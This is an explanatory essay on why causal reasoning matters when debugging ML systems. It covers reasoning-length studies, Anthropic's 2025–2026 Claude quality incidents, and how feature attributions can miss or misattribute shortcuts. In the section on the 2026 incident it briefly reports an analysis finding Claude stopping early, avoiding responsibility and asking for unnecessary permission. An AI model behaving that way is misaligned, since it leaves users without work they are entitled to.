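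*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that such gains eventually reverse. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning length went from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Difficulty can't explain either change, because the experimenters set the length. Making a model reason longer can therefore help or harm accuracy, depending on the length.

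But besides adding length, "Wait" prompts the model to doubt what it has just written. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forced restarts raised the average length from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy steadily fell. The additional text often replaced useful earlier work. A model made to reconsider a right answer up to 20 times is different from one that writes a long trace because it hasn't yet found an answer.

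*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) argues that longer reasoning hurts accuracy even when it isn't forced, because naturally long traces from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model show a similar decline. At 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 47.3% for natural traces and 48.2% for forced ones. This similarity is weak evidence, because hard questions could cause the decline among natural traces even if forcing causes the decline among forced ones. The sample is also small, with 312 natural traces above 8,000 tokens split into three length ranges. With about 104 traces in each range, the standard error is about 5 points, as large as the whole decline from 52.1% to 47.3%.

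Changing the limit on reasoning avoids the problem with "Wait", and raising it often helps. *Concise-9B* reports that accuracy on hard problems kept rising as the limit increased to 32,000 tokens and beyond. On the same kind of problems, the shorter of two traces was more often correct. The two results are consistent because a higher limit allows long attempts to finish. An engineer who lowered the limit because of the negative correlation would cut off some attempts that were going to succeed.

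The benefit of longer reasoning depends on the task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini on questions that mainly test knowledge. The model wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 gained over 6% on one set of factual questions when its reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but it gained nothing more at 2,048.

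Reasoning can also become shorter by accident. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant text in the prompt shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by up to 50%. In a related test on olympiad mathematics, a long prompt lowered accuracy mostly on medium and hard problems. The added text may also have distracted the model, so shorter reasoning may not explain the whole drop.

### Questions a model can sometimes solve

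He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *To Think or Not to Think* that the length of a reasoning trace matters mainly on questions a model sometimes solves. They grouped mathematics questions by how often three small Qwen3 models got them right. On questions with an accuracy between 25% and 75%, traces about as long as the average correct one did best, and much shorter or longer traces did worse. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference.

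Some of this pattern follows from grouping questions by how often the model solves them. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, the shorter and longer halves of its traces can differ in accuracy by at most 10 points, because neither half can exceed 100%. At 50%, they can differ by up to 100 points. Length would therefore seem to matter most in the middle group even if it had some effect everywhere. The result is still evidence against the common assumption that harder questions always benefit from more reasoning.

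He and colleagues then trained models with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for length:

reward = Y − L / maximum length

The smallest model wrote less on questions of every difficulty, and its accuracy improved on many of those it could partly solve. The reward favoured correct answers as well as penalising length, so the training may have improved accuracy in ways other than shortening answers. If the penalty had been the only change, the improvement would be strong evidence that length does harm. Later in training, a larger model's wrong answers started to grow longer despite the penalty. Rewarding long answers instead of penalising them led to more repetition. Because training on length changed what the models wrote as well as how much, it is hard to attribute any change in accuracy to length alone.

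### When length is a mediator

Subtracting question averages was the right adjustment for testing whether length causes errors, because difficulty comes before length and can affect both length and errors. That reason doesn't apply to adjusting for length itself.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied how difficulty relates to a model's internal activity. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If you treat each list as a point in space, a trace becomes a path. Its directness is

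distance from start to end / total distance travelled

A straight path has a directness of 1. If every step has the same size and a random direction, directness after n steps is about 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. These paths become less direct simply because they get longer.

The researchers estimated the difficulty of 500 competitive programming problems from Codeforces. Across six reasoning models, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73. They then used a regression to predict directness from the logarithm of trace length and subtracted the prediction. The median correlation between difficulty and the remainder was +0.41.

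Gjølbye and colleagues call length a confound. But a problem's difficulty is there before the model writes anything, so the length of a trace can't affect it. For the effect of difficulty on directness, length is a mediator:

difficulty → length → directness

The uncorrected correlation of −0.73 is therefore valid. Harder problems do tend to have less direct paths, largely because they lead to longer traces. The corrected figure measures only the relationship between difficulty and directness that length doesn't explain.

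Even for that question, the correction can mislead. Suppose backtracking makes a trace longer and also makes its path less direct:

difficulty → length ← backtracking → directness

Length is now also a collider. Among traces of equal length, those on easy problems must be long for some other reason, probably more backtracking. If so, their paths will be less direct than those on hard problems, even if difficulty has no separate effect on directness. This could produce a positive correlation like the one the researchers found. They claim a robust association but no causal mechanism, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

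Length can also mediate the effect of difficulty on accuracy, so an engineer who wants to know how much accuracy a model loses on harder questions shouldn't adjust for length.

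## Real causes that show no clear correlation: two incidents at Anthropic

Engineers can also rule out a real cause because it shows no clear correlation with the failures. This can happen when a fault affects few requests (dilution), when something else in the system hides it (masking), or when several faults are active at once (overlap).

Dilution is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the ticket model normally gets 10% of tickets wrong, and a fault in the serving software raises that to 60% for 0.8% of tickets. Overall accuracy falls by

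0.008 × 50 = 0.4 points

To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% level, the team would have to label about 90,000 tickets from before the fault and another 90,000 from after it. If the same fault reached 16% of tickets, accuracy would fall by 8 points, and about 300 tickets from each period would be enough.

As an example of masking, suppose the serving software garbles any ticket that contains an emoji, but an old filter strips emoji out first. Tickets with emoji do no worse than others, so the fault doesn't show up in the logs. If someone later deletes the filter, the failures begin and the deletion looks like the cause. Restoring the filter would stop the failures without fixing the serving software.

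When faults overlap, the total number of complaints can be misleading. Suppose one fault produces 40 complaints a day, and the team repairs it on the day another fault starts producing 60. Complaints rise from 40 to 60, so the repair seems useless or harmful.

Dilution, masking and overlap all contributed to two incidents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

### August and September 2025: three bugs in the servers

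In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

The earliest was a routing bug. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and users got worse answers. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

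Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with such an ordinary change. Making that connection would have given only part of the answer, because undoing the change would have removed most of the misrouting but left the original bug in place.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began to corrupt output. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might have an obvious syntax error.

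The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Claude chooses each token at random from the most probable candidates, and on Google's TPU chips it used a fast approximate method to find them. The bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

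An earlier workaround had hidden this compiler bug. Engineers added it in December 2024, after noticing that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. In August 2025, they traced the disappearances to parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision. They fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The compiler bug then began to affect answers. It was hard to study because its behaviour could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

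The three bugs affected different models at different times:

| Bug | Models | Active on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix released from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 25–28 August |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) to 4 September |

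Anthropic suspects that the compiler bug also affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

### Why users disagreed and the evaluations missed the decline

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Suppose 16% of requests go to the wrong servers and each user sends 20. If the software routed every request independently, 97% of users would have at least one misrouted request, and the average user would have about three. If all of a user's requests went to the same server as the first, 16% of users would have 20 misrouted requests and the rest would have none. The real system was somewhere in between. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

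Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. Complaints alone couldn't show how common the problems were, and they described different faults. For example, fixing Sonnet's routing would not have helped a user who saw Thai characters in an answer from Opus.

Finding one real cause could also make the investigation look finished. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice in which Anthropic blamed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 on a software rollout that it had since reversed. The dates match those of the output corruption on that model, but Sonnet 4 still had problems after the end date given in the notice.

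Past complaints had also made new ones easy to dismiss. Willison says that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. The Decoder reported that Anthropic investigated similar complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and found no widespread problem.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark may still count the final answer as correct. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company now plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. This matters especially for the routing bug, because a test that bypasses the production router can't detect a routing fault.

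Testing the faulty component directly would avoid the dilution. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one component at a time. Such a test could compare the approximate method's candidates with the exact ones at many batch sizes. It might still have missed the compiler bug, because that bug also depended on which operations ran before and after.

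There is outside evidence that users' opinions worsened, but it doesn't show how much each bug contributed. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compares Reddit posts from before and after the release of Claude 4.1 in August 2025 and finds that the share of negative posts rose by 6.4 points. It attributes the rise to an acknowledged bug in Opus 4.1 and to new weekly usage limits, which overlapped in time. It dates the bug to 28–31 August, whereas Anthropic says the bug affected Opus 4.1 on 25–28 August. Some of the suspicion also came before the evidence, as when one user urged others at the release to save proof of the model's quality before Anthropic secretly made it worse.

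### March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

The second incident began with complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes them to three changes in the software around the models. The company says the API was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could raise the setting again, but most kept the default. After complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

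On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug in a change meant to save computation. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to why it made an edit. The servers cache the processed conversation to avoid reprocessing it for every message, but the cached copy expires when the user is inactive. Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, since the servers would have to reprocess the conversation anyway. Instead, the program deleted it at every later turn of the session. The model had less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

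Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug had also passed code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find it and fixed it on 10 April. Its effect was also diluted, because it affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions that was.

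The caching bug also remained for three days after Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on 7 April, so a user with an affected session could easily have concluded that the effort setting made no difference.

The last change came on 16 April, when Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The model was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (such as reading a file or running a test) and usually no more than 100 in a final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

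Anthropic had introduced the limit together with Opus 4.7, so users could not tell whether a decline came from the new model or the new prompt. The ablation separated the two effects by keeping the model fixed. The company doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or their margins of error, and if it ran many, one may show a drop by chance. A similar drop in two models makes chance less likely, though the two results aren't fully independent because both models answered the same questions.

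### One bug, two complaints

In March, some users also complained that they were reaching their usage limits unusually quickly. Anthropic believes that the caching bug caused this too. Each deletion changed the conversation, so the stored copy no longer matched and the servers had to process more of the text again:

forgetfulness ← caching bug → cache misses → faster use of limits

On this account, the complaints about forgetfulness and about limits have a common cause. A team that investigated only the limits might look for a billing error, while a team that investigated only the forgetfulness might look for a fault in the model. The forgetfulness could also have used up some of the limits directly, if it made the model repeat work.

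The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the bug itself, and Anthropic qualifies the claim with "we believe". VentureBeat reported two other changes that could have had the same effect. On 6 March, Anthropic changed how long Claude Code's cache kept some conversations, and one user who analysed nearly 120,000 API calls argued that this raised costs. On 26 March, the day the caching bug appeared, Anthropic announced that session limits would run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. It expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before.

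We can't distinguish the caching bug from the peak-hour policy by start date, but their effects should differ. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and could use up limits at any time of day. The policy applied only at peak hours and didn't affect Team or Enterprise customers. If limits ran out faster mainly in resumed sessions, including those at weekends, the bug would be the better explanation. Anthropic hasn't published that comparison.

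### Was the decline deliberate?

Many users believed that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose to save computing power. The company denied this in both incidents, saying in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load" and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models.

The suspicion was understandable. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic statement that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Anthropic had also reduced reasoning effort deliberately, and its tests had shown a small loss of quality. This fits the denial only if "degrading a model" means changing the model itself, not the settings it runs with.

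Data on Claude's answers can't show why Anthropic lowered the effort level, because lower effort has the same effect on answers whether the company wants to shorten waits or save computing power. But the data could test the broader accusation that Anthropic lowers quality to cope with demand. If it does, the same questions should get worse answers at busy hours.

Anthropic wrote both postmortems, and outsiders can't inspect most of the systems involved. The most detailed outside analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, who examined 6,852 Claude Code session files. She reported that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shallower by late February. None of the three changes in the postmortem can explain that decline, because the earliest took effect on 4 March.

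Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a February update had hidden the reasoning from users and stored transcripts without reducing it, which probably distorted the analysis. But he also said that a change on 9 February, which let the model decide how long to reason, would have affected how deeply it reasoned. The reported decline may therefore be partly a measurement error and partly an effect of the 9 February change, which the postmortem doesn't mention.

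Another of Laurenzo's findings fits the postmortem better. According to TechRadar, cases of Claude stopping early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day afterwards. dev.ua notes that Claude generated the report, so its measurements need checking. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms she described closely match Anthropic's three causes. That seems overstated, because the February decline doesn't fit those causes and she published on 2 April, two weeks before one of them, the length limit, existed.

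Other measurements are weaker still. VentureBeat describes a widely shared benchmark result in which Opus 4.6's score fell by 15 points, but the earlier run used six tasks and the later one used 30. On the six shared tasks, the score fell by only 2.2 points. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, but gives few details of the method. Nolan also cites the firm Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks for Opus 4.7 and 51% for Opus 4.1. These figures compare two models and don't show that either got worse over time.

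Some complaints might have arisen without any decline in quality. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation, in which users' expectations rise and they notice more flaws. But habituation can't explain the bugs that engineers found in the code.

Independent research supports the idea that changes to the software around a model can alter its performance. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a similar programming tool, on 50 tasks while keeping the model fixed. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without solving significantly more tasks. Changes to the part that manages the conversation's context, where Anthropic's caching bug also occurred, were among those most often associated with worse results. The project's automated checks missed every specific decline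 that the researchers describe. With 50 tasks, though, the standard error of one release's score can reach 7 points, so a 3-point drop like the one Anthropic found could easily go unnoticed.

Outsiders can also monitor a model through its API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested a single token and its probability every hour from 189 API endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Where a provider reveals these probabilities, such monitoring could test a claim that its API has not changed. It could not have detected the caching bug or the length limit, because both were in Claude Code, outside the API.

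## Why explanations of a model's predictions can hide these errors

Engineers often try to find out which parts of an input led a model to a wrong answer. The most common tool is feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the model's output. Attributions and similar explanations can hide causal errors in three ways. An engineer may mistake a correct description of the model for a description of the world, the explanation may miss a shortcut nobody suspected, or it may point to a shortcut the model doesn't use.

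### How explanation methods work

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If a model's output is 3x1 − 2x2, the gradients are 3 and −2 for every input. In an image the features are pixels, and software usually displays their scores as a heat map.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input. Suppose a model's output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x produced the whole output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.5, so x gets a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Two other variants are SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies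 of the input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A contributor's Shapley value is its average marginal effect over all orders in which the contributors could be added. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the formula for feature j out of n features, which in slightly simpler notation is:

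φ(j) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

S runs through every set of features that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's output, or its accuracy, when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, the formula reduces to

φ(1) = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

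With 20 features, each feature's score is a sum over more than 500,000 sets, so practical tools such as SHAP approximate it. They must also fill in values for the unknown features, which SHAP usually does by drawing typical values as if all features were independent. A different choice can give different scores.

Concept activation methods measure how much a model depends on something a person can name, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. In the best-known version, TCAV, an engineer runs images with and without the tag through the model and records its internal activations. The engineer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, which gives a direction corresponding to the tag. The derivative of the model's output along this direction shows how sensitive the output is to the tag.

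A third kind of explanation ranks the training examples by their influence on one prediction. Influence functions estimate how the loss on test example t would change if training example i counted for more:

influence = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. The formula avoids retraining the model once for every training example, but its estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks.

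### Credit for a feature that predicts nothing

Suppose the support company uses language models as judges to score its chat assistant's answers, and some judges are more lenient than others. The team wants to estimate an answer's true quality, y. It knows the raw score, x1 = y + d, where d is the judge's leniency, and it has measured leniency separately, so x2 = d. The company assigns judges at random, which makes leniency independent of quality. The perfect predictor is

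x1 − x2 = (y + d) − d = y

Suppose the average quality is 6 and the average leniency is 0. A judge with a leniency of 2 gives an answer of quality 6 a raw score of 8. The model subtracts the leniency from the raw score and predicts 6, which is also the average prediction. SHAP's usual approximation compares each feature with its own average, so the raw score's attribution is 8 − 6 = +2 and leniency's is −(2 − 0) = −2. The two attributions are equal in size, although leniency is uncorrelated with quality.

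Shapley values based on accuracy also give leniency some credit. If quality and leniency vary equally, the raw score alone accounts for half of the variation in quality, leniency alone for none, and the two together for all of it. The raw score's share is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and leniency's is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25.

Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. The raw score is a collider:

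quality → raw score ← leniency

Among answers with a raw score of 8, those scored by lenient judges are worse on average, so the model is right to subtract leniency. This does not mean that lenient judges cause bad answers, and replacing them would not improve any answer.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) list popular methods that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP. They argue that an explanation is useful for debugging only if a high score guarantees that the feature is statistically associated with the target. That seems too strict for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs, because removing a suppressor such as x2 would make the model's estimates worse. But the requirement matters when someone uses the scores to find a cause or to judge whether a model is fair. They point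 out that a hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex may be exploiting that information, or may be using it to remove the effect of sex from another feature.

Editing the input can't establish that leniency matters. If someone changes x2 from 2 to 0 and leaves the raw score at 8, the prediction rises from 6 to 8. But if the judge became less lenient, the raw score would also fall to 6, and the prediction would stay at 6. Haufe and colleagues note that removing a suppressor also lowers accuracy, so these attributions pass the standard check on an explanation, which is to delete the top-ranked features and see whether performance drops.

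Real suppressors are rarely this simple. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the scores for a noisier version, with two features whose noise is correlated, in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. At a correlation of 0.8 and the variances in their illustration, the best linear model gives the suppressor about as much weight as the informative feature. In other settings the suppressor gets more than twice as much, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't rule out suppressors. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods did poorly on data with suppressors.

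A few methods gave the suppressor no credit. The "pattern" method scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the judge example, the output is y, so the raw score's own score is the variance of y and leniency's is zero. But a method that scores one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a system fails whenever exactly one of two settings is on, and each is on half the time, independently of the other. The failure rate is 50% whether the first setting is on or off, and likewise for the second. Martin and Haufe illustrate this point with the product of two variables that are each 0 or 1. That product can be 1 only when both variables are 1, so it is correlated with each and their example doesn't work, though it would with values of −1 and 1.

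Their solution changes the Shapley formula. When it measures the contribution of one feature, it treats the other features as set by intervention rather than observed. Their main example is a blood glucose test that patients take after breakfast. In their numbers, a reading of 125 implies a 96% chance of diabetes for a patient with a carbohydrate intake of 20, but only 3% for one with an intake of 60, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values make it look as if a big breakfast protects against diabetes, while the modified values attribute no effect to breakfast. But calculating the modified values requires knowing the causal graph and ruling out hidden confounders, and an engineer who knew that much about a failing system would have little need for an attribution.

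A feature that does correlate with the outcome can mislead in the same way. An attribution would correctly show that cache misses dominate the regression that Iqbal and colleagues fitted, but more cache misses don't raise throughput.

### Features that share the credit

Attributions also depend on which other features are in the data. Suppose ticket length accounts for 60% of the variation in a model's error rate, and the customer's region, which is independent of length, accounts for the other 40%. If the logs include three almost perfectly correlated measures of length (words, characters and tokens), Shapley values will give each about 20%. Region then ranks first, although length matters more. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes this as dilution, which occurs because in most of the orders in which features can be added, another copy of the feature has already supplied the information.

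The weights of a linear model can be worse, because duplicate features leave them undetermined. If x1 and x2 are identical, the formulas 2x1, x1 + x2 and 5x1 − 3x2 make the same predictions. But judging by their gradients, x2 is irrelevant in the first formula, as important as x1 in the second, and works in the opposite direction in the third.

Partial overlap distorts the search for a root cause. *MinShap* (2026) uses a simple chain:

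X1 → X2 → X3 → Y

Each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise of the same size. Alone, X1 accounts for 1 unit of the variance in Y, X2 for 2 and X3 for 3, and all three together still account for only 3. Averaging over the six possible orders gives these Shapley values:

| Feature | Shapley value | Share of the credit | Effect on Y of raising the feature by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
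| X1 | 0.33 | 11% | 1 |
| X2 | 0.83 | 28% | 1 |
| X3 | 1.83 | 61% | 1 |

X1 and X2 get too much credit if the goal is to choose inputs for a model, as *MinShap* assumes, because neither improves the prediction once X3 is known. But for someone tracing a failure, X1 gets too little credit, because it ranks last even though it starts the chain and intervening on it changes Y as much as intervening on X3 does. X2 and X3 rank higher because they contain noise that X1 does not and that also affects Y.

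Better approximations of Shapley values would not remove these problems. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can assign zero to a feature that is relevant to a prediction and a nonzero score to an irrelevant one. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, conclude that the available fixes introduce further complications, including the need for causal reasoning.

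### Shortcuts that heat maps have exposed

Explanations have nevertheless helped researchers find real shortcuts. Haufe and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used attribution methods to help uncover a model's reliance on a watermark in its images. Such models are called "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. In another well-known case, a heat map showed that a model recognized wolves by the snow behind them.

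Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a shortcut of this kind. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained model could classify 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal in the picture. They compared heat maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal one that highlighted only the background, using a similarity score (1 means identical). Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two below 0.1. They emphasize higher scores, of 0.78 to 0.98, but those come from comparing the methods with a map made partly from the model's own attributions for the background, so some agreement was guaranteed.

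Wrong labels in the training data were harder to find. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared heat maps of the same training image from two models, one that had learned the right label and one that had learned the wrong one. The maps' similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so an engineer looking at them would probably not notice a mislabelled example.

The watermark, the snow and the bamboo forest were all visible in the images that people inspected, but an engineer can't count on that. If 2% of a hospital's images carry a tag and an engineer looks at 20 heat maps chosen at random, there is a 67% chance (0.98^20) that none of them shows a tagged image.

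### Planted shortcuts in X-rays

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag. The researchers tested whether explanations would reveal that reliance.

The researchers used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For each task, they planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-ray task, for example, the model had to sort images into five stages of bone development, and the researchers put the tag "MGH" on images of children who had not reached puberty.

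To check that a model used the signal, the researchers took images without the signal that the model had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured the fraction that switched to the planted class. If adding the tag switches 450 of 500 untagged X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

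They then compared heat maps from the two kinds of model. By their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They used three measures:

- Known signal: how closely a spurious model's heat map for an image with the signal matches an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern: how closely a spurious model's heat map for an ordinary image matches a normal model's. A high value is bad, because an engineer who sees only ordinary images would get no warning.
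- False alarm: how closely the two models' heat maps match on an image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model then looks as suspicious as the spurious one.

These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
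| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, and the researchers report that the methods could show the stripes too. Guided backpropagation was the best at showing the tag but also the most likely to make a spurious model look normal. The methods did badly on the blur, but this result needs confirmation because an appendix table that appears to make the same comparison with the ideal map gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur models.

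The false alarms are the most worrying result. In the dog photographs, the researchers also compared the normal models' heat maps with the ideal map for a model that relies on the tag. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.81, almost as high as the 0.71 to 0.88 for models that did rely on it. With plain gradients, the normal models matched the ideal map slightly better than the tag-reliant models did (0.76 against 0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. She could have found out by adding the tag to other images and counting the changed answers, as the researchers did at the outset.

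The paper's claim that heat maps give no warning on ordinary images is less well supported. Apart from guided backpropagation, the methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, which counts as weak similarity under the researchers' rule, so the two models' maps did differ. Whether that difference amounts to a warning depends on how much two normal models trained from different random seeds differ, and the tables don't include that comparison. In practice, the engineer in the story has no normal model to compare with.

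TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them directly, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist or a finger joint, a statistical test showed no difference between spurious and normal models. TCAV seemed less prone to false alarms than the heat maps, but someone has to suspect the tag before they can test for it.

Ranking the training examples worked for all three signals, as long as the test image contained the signal. For a tagged X-ray, the top-ranked training images were mostly tagged too. But one common measure of a ranking's quality is the share of top-ranked examples that belong to the test image's class. Every tagged training image belonged to the same class, so this measure improved when the model relied on the tag, and an engineer who trusted it would have preferred the faulty model.

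### A classifier that reads the explanations

Heat maps may contain evidence that people can't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the earlier 2022 study by replacing the human observer with a trained classifier. They used two sets of computer-generated images of simple shapes and planted a signal in them (a small square, a stripe or random noise). For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind. It then had to identify which kind of model had produced explanations from the remaining 60, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

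| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes (dSprites) | Accuracy on 3D scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Ranking of training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the 3D scenes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when given heat maps of images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues say that these maps show no obvious sign a person could use.

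This shows that the information is there, but it doesn't give engineers a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier had learned from 70 models with the exact shortcut it was meant to detect, and an engineer who could train those models would already know what to look for. The classifier may also have learned other differences in how the two groups of models were trained.

The reply does expose a weakness in the earlier study's similarity scores. In one of Cardozo and colleagues' tests, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1.0 on the known-signal measure, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random images scored almost zero. The measure evidently depends on details such as how the researchers scale the images, so small differences in score between methods mean little.

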